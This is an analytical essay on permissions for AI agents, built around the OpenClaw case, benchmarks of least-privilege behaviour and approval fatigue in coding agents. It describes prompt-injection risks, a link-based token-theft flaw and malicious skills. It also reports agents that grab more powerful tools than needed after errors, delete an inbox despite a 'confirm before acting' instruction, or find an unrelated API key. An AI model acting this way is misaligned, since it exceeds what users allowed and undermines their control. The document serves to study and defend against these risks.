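People adopted OpenClaw extremely quickly after a post on the site Hacker News drew attention to it in late January. *Agents Unleashed* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 2 million visitors and millions of installations within a few days. By 3 March, more than 250,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, according to a post that Tsai (2026) quotes. A star is only a bookmark, but OpenClaw then had more of them than React, one of the most widely used tools for building websites.

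### What OpenClaw allowed by default

The project's developers knew that broad access was risky. Their security guide, written when the project was called Clawdbot, describes shell access (the ability to run commands on the user's machine) as "spicy" and advises users to start with the smallest access that works. New installations still started with a broad set of coding and system tools.

In a later version of the guide, OpenClaw says the agent can run commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. The guide calls this default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The same page offers a "hardened baseline", a short configuration that blocks commands and file access. Each user had to find this control and switch it on, so the delay was in adoption, as with GitHub's fine-grained tokens.

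The developers' argument for this default was that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted user per installation. Its gateway, the program that connects the agent to messages and tools, accepts connections only from the same machine unless the user changes the setting. If the only person giving orders owns the computer, an approval prompt before each command mostly makes the owner repeat the order. But the agent also reads email and web pages, whose authors can give it orders through prompt injection.

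Steinberger adds that OpenClaw is not very different from a coding agent with its permission checks turned off, and says every engineer he knows runs one that way. That may be a fair defence for engineers, but newcomers on Discord were asking what a terminal was. He told them not to use OpenClaw yet, and they installed it anyway. This is the transfer of work that Anderson described, and it left securing the system to people who could not do it.

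An instruction does not restrict an agent the way a permission does. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, a user told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete the contents of an inbox. The user could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The instruction was only more text for the model to interpret, but a mail token without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did.

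### Exposed installations and malicious add-ons

*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, cites reports from late March 2026 that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the public internet. According to these reports, attackers could directly take over more than 15,000 of them by known methods. The counts come from third-party scans, and a reachable installation is not necessarily vulnerable. Still, OpenClaw's designers meant the gateway to be reachable only from the machine it runs on. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to misconfigured containers, cloud hosting and deliberate choices by users.

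Steinberger was annoyed when researchers reported such installations as flaws in OpenClaw, because its documentation told users not to set it up that way. He later accepted the reports because he had made the unsafe configuration possible.

Keeping the gateway local did not remove the danger either. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that an attacker could exploit with a link. When the victim clicked it, the victim's browser connected to a gateway the attacker controlled and sent it the victim's authentication token. The attacker could then run commands on the victim's machine.

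OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, brought a further risk. A skill can combine written instructions with code, and developers share skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) reports that Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills there, and that the ToxicSkills study found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, about 1.9%. Carelessly written skills are much more common than malicious ones. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit by Liu and colleagues that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-made tools for agents.

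ClawHub fits both Anderson's argument and Choi and colleagues' addition to it. An open marketplace attracts developers quickly, and their skills make the agent more useful. This draws many users, who in turn attract attackers.

### The default that OpenClaw narrowed and then restored

In early March 2026, OpenClaw version 2026.3.2 began giving new installations a "messaging" set of tools by default, in place of the broad coding and system tools (OpenClaw, 2026). Users who wanted the broader set had to choose it. The release notes list this change under "Breaking", the heading for changes that may stop existing uses from working.

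Users soon complained. CoClaw, a third-party guide, describes an agent that could hold a conversation but not read files, edit code or run commands. It cites one user who reported that OpenClaw had become "chat-only" and another whose agent could not open a file in its own workspace.

OpenClaw's developers then reversed the change and labelled the reversal a "fix". It made "coding" the default again for new local installations and restored the file and command tools. It did not change the settings of users who had chosen their own set of tools.

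This episode is small, but it's the most direct evidence in the OpenClaw case that early access makes later permissions harder to add. Users had learned to expect the agent to act, and they treated the loss of access as a bug. The developers had already built the narrower setting, so engineering work was not the obstacle.

Restrictions that took less away from ordinary users were easier to add. At the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) began blocking skill installations by default if the safety scan found critically dangerous code or failed to run. OpenClaw's *Get started* describes a later feature for recurring tasks, which lets users see and revoke the standing permissions they have given. A reusable permission can also be limited to one exact command in one folder.

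About ten months after its first release, OpenClaw still grants broad access by default. *The trust boundary*, a September 2026 page of its documentation, confirms that the gateway now refuses outside connections without working authentication. But sandboxing is still off by default and commands still run on the user's machine without prompts, so a new user has to turn these controls on.

AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* summarises a later talk by Steinberger about securing the project. The project was five months old and had received 1,142 security advisories, about 17 a day, with 99 of them labelled "critical". By his account, AI tools had produced many of the reports, and some of the severe ones described setups that hardly anyone used. Volunteers still had to read every report, few reports came with a usable fix, and a rushed fix could break the product. Engineers from companies, particularly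 NVIDIA, helped with the review.

### How well Anderson's argument fits OpenClaw

OpenClaw's outcome fits Anderson's argument about companies that rush to capture a market, but Steinberger's motive doesn't. He says he built it for fun, and Fortune (2026) reports that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on it. He doesn't appear to have weighed market share against security.

The argument can still hold even if nobody made the calculation. Many start-ups were building agents in 2025, presumably with different levels of caution. If users prefer the agent that can do the most on the first day, the most permissive project wins whether or not its creator planned it. OpenClaw's popularity doesn't prove that this happened, since it also differed from its rivals in price, humour and its use of familiar messaging apps. But the voice message and the complaints in March both suggest that broad access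 was a large part of the appeal.

Lock-in is the part that fits least well. OpenClaw's code is open, it works with models from several companies, and it keeps much of its data in files on the user's machine. MCP makes switching even easier, because a developer can write one server for many agent products. If users can leave easily, an early lead is worth less and a later, safer product has a better chance. In the example above, that would raise the late launch's share above 25% and lower the threshold for waiting.

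### OpenAI, Meta and the contest for consumer agents

Steinberger benefited from his early lead. On 15 February 2026, less than three months after the first release, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Fortune reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also contacted him personally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement that Tsai reproduces that he expected personal agents to quickly become "core to our product offerings". OpenClaw was to move to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support.

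OpenAI's consumer agent, Dots, now competes with Meta's, Muse. The access such agents request by default is a better test of Anderson's argument than OpenClaw is. Both companies have the resources to build scoped permissions before launch, so a shortage of engineers would not explain a launch with broad access. They also have more to lose from a public failure than a lone developer does.

Steinberger's next aim was an agent "that even my mum can use", which he said would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely", according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (2026). Anderson would predict this order, in which OpenClaw established demand with broad access and the thought about safety was to come later.

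### The case for leaving permissions until later

Most new protocols and products fail, and money spent on permissions for a failed product is wasted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team can build scoped permissions for $2 million before launch or for $3 million after the product succeeds. If the product has a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected cost of waiting is only $300,000. Padilla's scan found many short-lived servers, which suggests that such failures are common among agent projects.

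The calculation leaves out losses before the team adds the permissions. It also depends on the later price staying at $3 million, which OpenClaw's experience in March makes doubtful. Both problems grow with the number of users, so the case for waiting is strong for a prototype but weak for a product that thousands of people have connected to their email.

Releasing software early also gives developers information from its users. August and Niculescu (2013), who studied when software firms should release their products, point out that users' error reports make bugs cheaper to find and fix. They quote Microsoft's claim that such reports helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update. Permissions might benefit in the same way, since nobody could have listed in advance everything people would ask OpenClaw to do, and a scope designed too early may divide access in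 the wrong places.

But error reports mostly show where agents have too little access. Those agents fail at once and users complain, as OpenClaw's users did, while nobody reports excess access until something goes wrong. A platform that relies on complaints will therefore keep widening access. To learn which permissions it can remove, it has to record which ones agents use.

Competition can also favour security after launch. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws shared by several vendors and found that a vendor's patching time depended on both rivals in the same market and vendors in other markets with the same flaw. But they studied repairs to defects, and broad default permissions are usually a deliberate choice, so the finding may not apply to them.

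Business buyers may be the strongest reason to expect better controls. An employer that connects an agent to customer records has more to lose than a hobbyist and more ability to refuse. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026) mentions companies that restricted internal use of OpenClaw over privacy concerns, though SecureMac sells security software and doesn't say how many companies did so. The founder of AI.com, who had bought the domain for $70 million, saw a market in such concerns and advertised an "easy-to-use and secure" version of OpenClaw. Willison (2026) noted in February that visitors to the site could only reserve a username so far.

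OpenClaw's documentation shows how a project can respond to business buyers without changing much for anyone else. A company can configure what the documentation calls an "enterprise posture", with sandboxes and stricter approval, then run a command to check that the settings are in force. A person who installs the same software at home still gets an agent that runs commands without asking.

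## What narrow permissions cost to build

OpenClaw's developers had already built the narrow default that they withdrew in March 2026. Before most integrations can have one, the service has to divide its powers into smaller permissions, and then someone has to work out which of them a task needs.

### Permissions made for people and fixed programs

Agents mostly use permissions that services created for people or for fixed applications. Document stores such as Drive and code hosts such as GitHub offer roles like reader and maintainer, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes as human-centric. A maintainer can do many things that the job rarely requires, and an employer relies on the person's judgement not to do them. OAuth scopes suit an application whose developer knows in advance which rights it will use, such as the photo-printing service in the OAuth standard.

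An agent needs permissions that match the user's request. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks only for a transfer of $100 to Bob, while OAuth can let the application make transfers in general. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that the server can't distinguish the requested transfer from any other that the scope permits.

Adding a finer scope takes a service's engineers a lot of work. They have to decide where its boundary lies, change every part of the software that checks permissions, document the scope, and help developers who choose the wrong one. The testing work grows fastest, because ten scopes that a user can accept or refuse separately allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. No team tests them all, so users discover some of the failures. Four years after their launch, GitHub's fine-grained tokens still cannot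 do everything classic tokens can.

The people who do this work often gain little from it:

| Work or cost | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Defining, documenting and testing a finer scope | The service | Users, and other people whose data is in their accounts |
| Requesting few scopes and handling refusals | The integrator | The same people |
| Letting an agent ask for more access during a task | The platform | Users and integrators |
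| Choosing permissions and updating them | The user, or an employer's administrator | The user, the employer, and other people whose data is in the account |
| Tasks that fail because a right is missing | The user, then the integrator through complaints | Nobody |

### Missing rights cause complaints, but excess rights don't

If an agent lacks a permission it needs, the service refuses the call, the task fails, and the user may complain the same day. Unneeded permissions don't stop the task from succeeding, so they build up. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that build and test code automatically.

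Finding an unnecessary permission takes deliberate effort. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks the permissions in a project's instruction files for coding agents. It reruns a task in a sandbox with one permission removed. If the output passes the functional tests with and without the permission, the task didn't need it. Testing 40 permissions on 100 typical tasks this way would take 4,000 restricted runs. The results can also mislead when either of two permissions would do, because each looks unnecessary on its own but removing both breaks the task.

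Suppose, as an invented example, that narrow access makes 1 task in 50 fail, and each failure costs the integrator $5 in support and lost business. Broad access avoids these failures, but 1 task in 100,000 causes a $20,000 loss. After 1,000 tasks, an integrator with narrow access has seen about 20 failures, while one with broad access has a 99% chance of having seen no loss at all. Yet broad access costs twice as much on average, at 20 cents per task compared with 10 cents for narrow access.

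Let *p* be the chance that narrow access makes a task fail and *F* the cost of that failure to the integrator. Let *q* be the chance that broad access leads to a loss and *L* the size of the loss. With λ again as the internalised share, and leaving out the cost of building the scopes, the integrator gains from narrow access only if

λ × *q* × *L* > *p* × *F*.

In the example, the integrator will choose narrow access only if λ × 20 cents exceeds 10 cents, which means it must bear more than half of the losses. Better prediction would lower that threshold. If narrow access failed in 1 task in 500, it would cost 1 cent per task, and an integrator who bore a tenth of the losses would choose it. If it failed in 1 task in 20, it would cost 25 cents per task, and even an integrator who bore every loss would choose broad access.

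### Predicting what an agent will need

*p* depends on how well anyone can predict what an agent will need, which often becomes clear only as it works. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to carry a change to a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with the first file, a test for that file, and the command that runs the test, and reaches the second file later. A fixed list of permissions must either leave out the second file, so the task fails, or keep it open for the whole run. PORTICO, the paper's system, grants the extra access when the agent reaches that stage and withdraws it afterwards, but somebody still has to declare in advance that the task may need it.

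Even complete knowledge of a task may not identify a single narrowest set of scopes, because two different sets can both be sufficient without either containing a scope that could be removed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds this for 3.2% of Google tasks and 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365. The sets always permit different operations, so someone has to decide which extra operations are less dangerous. The gap between the two companies suggests that much of the problem comes from how a service divides its scopes.

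*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could write the permissions itself. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line. The model uses the instruction and the environment to list which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task. Automatic tests showed whether the agent could finish the task under the model's list and whether an attack would succeed.

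Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and, on the same benchmark, granted unused or sensitive ones. A developer could correct for errors in one direction, for example by always granting slightly more, but here that may restore the missing permissions while leaving the dangerous ones in place. Giving the models more reasoning time didn't help, because it made each one more consistently too broad or too tight.

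Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry separately and removed any it could not justify. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often on every model. AuthBench covers files on one machine, so it doesn't show how well models would choose scopes for a mailbox or a bank account.

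### Agents use power they don't need

Broad permissions would matter less if agents didn't use the ones they didn't need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system with its usual checks. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory at once.

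The agent has five turns, and the ordinary tools return temporary errors such as a failed connection. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

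Tool failures caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but used one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Agents seem to respond to errors by switching to a more powerful tool, even when trying again would work.

ToolPrivBench casts doubt on an easy way to find the right permissions, which is to record the rights that agents use and keep only those. A platform that did this would also keep the powerful tools that its agents had used needlessly. The benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can predict the right permissions, since the agent already has all six tools.

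More capable models don't reliably avoid taking more power than a task needs. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of how agents use skills, found that most models did this in a quarter to a third of cases, even when the smallest sufficient set of tools was clear. GPT-5.4 was less safe than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting.

### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The agent could ignore these labels. In other runs, they told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error, with or without the labels. As a control, they used irrelevant labels that gave each tool's response time.

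The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, were:

| What the agent saw | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
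| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools but hardly changed how often the agent eventually used one. In a scenario about publishing an article, the agent without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool successfully.

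Labels alone reduced early use by 24% to 69% on six of the models, though on most of these they mainly delayed the switch, as on Qwen3.5. Irrelevant labels didn't reduce early use on any of them, so the content of the label mattered, not just the extra text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool in any condition, but it often stopped after the errors and reported them, which counted as an unfinished task.

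A language model cheaply drafted the labels for all 3,264 tools, and the runs on the five largest models cost about $118. The labels kept most of their effect on the two smaller Qwen models tested with 30% of the cost values replaced by random numbers. That helps a developer who labels tools imperfectly, but it also means that an attacker who can change a label may be able to steer the agent.

Both studies used simulated tools and made only the ordinary ones fail, which probably exaggerates how often agents would misuse powerful tools in practice. Without the failures, two of the Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6–8% of scenarios. The rate for a single model can also vary widely between studies, as with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 55.9% in the original and 12.9% in the repeat. The studies are much better evidence for the effect of failures than for any model's exact rate.

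Training can help, but the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid excess authority and cut such events from 4.56% to 0.79% on their own test tasks. On ToolPrivBench, the model's rate fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. Further training on tasks in the style of that benchmark lowered it to 38.1%.

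### Asking for access when a task needs it

MCP's step-up authorization reduces the need to predict which scopes an agent will use, because the agent can start with few and request more when a call fails. But each new token keeps the old scopes, so an agent that does varied work gradually gains broad access unless somebody narrows it again. A person also has to approve each request.

A service could instead issue a credential for one task. In Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, the credential expires with the task, and a thief cannot use a stolen token without a separate key held by the software that runs the agent. Some of the parts already exist. A GitHub App can obtain tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry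 structured details of what a token should allow. Such a request could name the amount and recipient of the payment to Bob.

Someone or something still has to decide which permissions each credential should contain. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) uses a small classifier model that reads the task and selects permissions from a list. The classifier took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics processor and matched a leading model's performance. It decides in milliseconds, whereas a company granting permissions to human staff needs a request and someone to approve it. Choosing from a list of named permissions is easier than writing rules for individual files, so this result doesn't contradict AuthBench.

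Limiting an agent to the permissions of its role removed 27.9% of the excess access, weighted by severity. Adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%. Permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the classifier's remaining over-granting, because the same permission covers both harmless and sensitive data. The service or the company that owns the data has to split that permission, since a better classifier cannot fix the problem.

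*Beyond OAuth* derives the authorization from the user's request, using software that sits between the agent and its tools. In its benchmark, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call, without any changes to the tools. Everyday requests like "pay the usual bills" may be harder, because they don't specify exactly what the user permits the way "transfer $100 to Bob" does.

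### Enforcing rules outside the model

Another approach keeps the broad token but checks each call before it reaches the service. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes Progent, which does this with rules about tool names and their arguments. For example, a rule could let an agent read issues only in the repository the user named. Ordinary code applies the rule, so a prompt injection cannot override it. Progent can narrow the rules automatically but needs approval to widen them.

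Writing such rules for every tool takes a lot of work. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. MiniScope reduces the work by deriving a hierarchy of permissions automatically, so a company doesn't have to write each policy by hand.

Checking each call separately doesn't catch every problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* notes that the information that justified a call may have gone out of date. A series of permitted calls can also add up to something harmful. An agent may need to read one customer's record to do its job, but reading 5,000 may be a data leak. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on such accumulation as one of the main gaps in current designs.

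A gateway routes an agent's calls through one point and applies the rules there. Integrators then don't each have to build the same checks, and the gateway works even if the service never improves its scopes. Cloudflare, which sells network security, would also use the recorded activity to propose narrower or wider permissions for later tasks. ToolPrivBench gives reason for caution, since the record will include powerful tools that the agent used but didn't need. A gateway also can't stop an agent that finds another route, such as the OpenAI key that OpenClaw found on Steinberger's machine.

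Enforcing permissions also leaves users paying for computing time on failed tasks. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents that ran into security restrictions tended to keep going until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, instead of stopping early.

### Putting a price on extra access

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a scheme for lending rights to agents that is meant to combine narrow initial permissions with fewer interruptions. The agent has a small set of free rights and can borrow others for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. A component outside the model issues the credentials and revokes them when the loan ends or the budget runs out.

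In the simplest case, the price per minute is

*s* × (total weight of the borrowed rights).

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change or send something outside. If the session already involves a fraction φ of these three, *s* = 1/(1 − φ), so *s* is 1.5 with one present and 3 with two. The issuer always refuses the third.

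Suppose an agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted text, and now has to fix a build in the same public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, because writing to a public repository adds the second element. The agent reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for another six. Repeated requests raise the second rate slightly, to 14 units a minute, so the job uses (6 × 1.5) + (6 × 14) = 93 units. Borrowing both rights for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

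In a second simulated task, a prompt injection tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget limits how much the agent can read, stopping it after it has borrowed access to eight private repositories. The main protection in this example is the fixed ban on the third element, which prevents the agent from publishing the code.

An administrator has to set the scheme's budgets and correctly label which data is sensitive and which tools can send it out. Every credential also has to pass through the issuer, so one forgotten token in a configuration file can defeat the scheme. Moving private code to a public repository is sometimes legitimate, but it needs an exception. The labelling experiment gives reason to doubt that agents will respond to visible prices unless they have clear instructions.

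### Tools for companies that can pay

MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June 2026, reduces a different burden. Under MCP's standard procedure, each employee has to connect to each server separately. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026), one of MCP's core maintainers, writes that this "per-user authorization tax" leaves most of a company's available data and tools unconnected, but gives no count to support the claim.

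With the extension, an administrator approves an MCP server once in the company's identity provider, the system that handles employee logins. When an employee logs in, the agent's client receives a signed statement of who the employee is. The client exchanges this statement for an access token from the MCP server's authorization server, and the employee sees no consent page. The administrator can also deny access centrally and keep personal accounts out of work tools. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic, Visual Studio Code and services including Asana and Figma also adopted it.

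This makes access easier to manage, but not necessarily narrower. Access follows the groups and roles that employees already have, and an employee's role usually covers far more than one task. If the "tax" did keep most connections switched off, removing it may also increase agents' total access. The company gains control over which servers its agents can reach, but still needs another way to limit what they do there.

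Microsoft announced new controls on 19 October as part of Microsoft 365 E7, an enterprise subscription, and the security system Project Perception (Abdo, 2026, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*). The controls grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk score rises, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*. For example, a company could stop an agent from changing data but let it continue to read (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks*). This may save some of the work that would be lost in a complete shutdown.

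A risk score is another prediction, and a wrong one may interrupt an unusual but legitimate task or miss an attack that looks like ordinary work. Small organisations may also have to do without some of the controls. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), a guide for nonprofits, separates the controls that require E7 from those that don't.

### Technical difficulty or weak incentives?

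Technical difficulty is a good explanation for why permissions don't fit each task exactly. AuthBench shows that models err toward both too much and too little access, and some tasks have no single smallest set of scopes. In the earlier formula, *p* may be so high that even a company bearing every loss would choose broader access.

The difficulty of predicting what an agent will need is a poor explanation for the broadest permissions. An agent that summarises issues clearly doesn't need to change code, and GitHub already offered tokens without that right when Invariant Labs staged its demonstration. GitHub workflows are stronger evidence. Developers write a workflow's steps in advance, so its needs are far easier to predict than an agent's, yet almost all workflows had excess rights. Weak incentives and defaults that nobody had reason to change fit that result better than unpredictability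 does.

The two explanations also reinforce each other, because a service has little reason to split a coarse scope if integrators won't request the narrower one, and integrators can't request a scope that doesn't exist. Large companies can break this deadlock by paying for controls, which Microsoft and Okta now sell to them. Someone who connects an agent to a personal mailbox has no administrator to choose the permissions and usually decides by clicking a button on a consent page.

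## Why users approve broad access

Refusing an agent's access request takes effort, users have to understand what the request permits, and many consent pages only let them accept or refuse the whole request. Without these obstacles, more users might refuse access they thought was too broad, and platforms would lose customers until they asked for less.

### The cost of reading a request

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. The advice protects them from losses that are mostly small or speculative, and the effort of following it far outweighs those losses. Herley wrote about passwords and browser warnings, but the argument also applies to an agent that keeps asking for approval.

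An example with invented figures shows why users approve broad access. A developer's agent asks for approval 60 times a day. Reading a request carefully takes 15 seconds longer than clicking "Allow", and the developer's time is worth $36 an hour, or one cent a second. One request in 100,000 is dangerous and causes a $20,000 loss if the developer approves it. Careful reading catches half of the dangerous requests.

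Reading all 60 requests takes 15 minutes, which costs $9. It prevents half of the expected loss of $12 a day, or $6, so even a developer who bore the whole loss would do better to click without reading. One who bears a quarter of it spends $9 to save $1.50. Developers also learn from experience to click without reading, because every prompt takes effort to read, while a dangerous request arrives about once in seven years of working days.

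For a single request, reading is worthwhile only if

λ × *d* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Here λ is the user's share of the loss, since the user is now the party able to prevent it. *d* is the share of dangerous requests that reading catches, *q* is the chance that a request is dangerous, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the cost of the user's time. In the example, the developer who bears a quarter of the loss gains 2.5 cents from reading a request but spends 15 cents' worth of time on it.

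The burden of reading a permission prompt falls on the user, not on the company that added it. In a talk on *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme (2011) described every unnecessary prompt as a negative externality, because it uses up attention that other warnings need. For example, an unnecessary request to list files makes the user less likely to read the next request, which may be to delete them.

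### Android's list of permissions

Phone users faced similar requests long before users of AI agents did. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. To test whether the list worked, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones (*Android Permissions*, 2012).

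About 17% of people in each study looked at the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 10 of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess did not know that the permissions list existed. Another 10 knew about it but didn't look, and three of them volunteered that they used to look.

Reading the permission list would not have helped most users. Only eight of the 302 people who answered three quiz questions about what permissions allow got all three right. The permission to place calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed credit card purchases as knew it allowed calls. Even the researchers discovered only later that any app could view or edit the photo library without a permission.

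A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions. But cancelling meant giving up the app, even if the user objected to only one permission.

### What Android changed in 2015

With Android 6.0, Google moved permission requests to when an app needs the permission. Users could now deny an app microphone access and still keep the app, or revoke the permission later in settings. *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* (Lake, 2015) told developers that the change would also make apps quicker to install and stop new permissions from blocking updates. Google could therefore offer developers something in return for the extra work, which a platform that narrows an agent's access often can't do.

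The new system applied only to apps built for Android 6.0 or later, so older apps still received all their permissions at installation. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, collected the settings of 4,636 Android users in 2018 and found that 61.8% still had at least one such app. The new control still had gaps after three years, even though the maker of the operating system was behind it.

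The shorter requests were also hard to understand. Only 6.1% of the people Shen and colleagues surveyed could accurately work out what the permission groups covered. Approving a request to "make and manage phone calls", for instance, also let an app read the phone's unique identifier.

Users did refuse some requests once they could refuse each one separately. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia et al., 2021) recorded about 36,000 decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who ran a monitoring app on their own phones for 30 days and refused 16.7% of requests. People willing to install a monitoring app for $10 may guard their data less than most, so the rate among all users could be higher.

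Participants refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected at that moment, compared with 12.2% of those they had expected. They refused 7.1% of requests when the app explained them and 15.4% when it did not. The explanations may have helped people understand the requests, or may just have persuaded them. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 apps in which a significant proportion of the explanations were wrong.

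Asking for permission only once also means that users don't review later uses. In the online survey for *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, people who saw an app use a resource after they pressed a button did not expect it to use the same resource in the background. An agent with standing permission to read mail raises the same problem, because the user approves it for one task and the agent may use it in another.

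### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to requests when they have to approve too many.

If nearly all the commands were safe and useful, a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users approve requests carelessly. A better test is to show people a request they should refuse.

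Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the company funded, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

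The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own code. Anthropic also published the result to justify removing most prompts from its product. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss because the testers had equally little to lose throughout. However, those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through them faster.

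For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

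Some users avoid the decision altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and linked 105 to user review. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt gave too little information to judge the action in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

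### What Anthropic built instead

Anthropic's response was auto mode, which it introduced in March 2026. A classifier, itself a language model, now makes most of the decisions that users used to make:

1. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside tools, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
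3. If the quick check raises a concern, the classifier reasons about the action before it decides.
4. A blocked agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

An agent's explanations can persuade a person at a permission prompt to make a bad decision, but they can't persuade the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the explanations.

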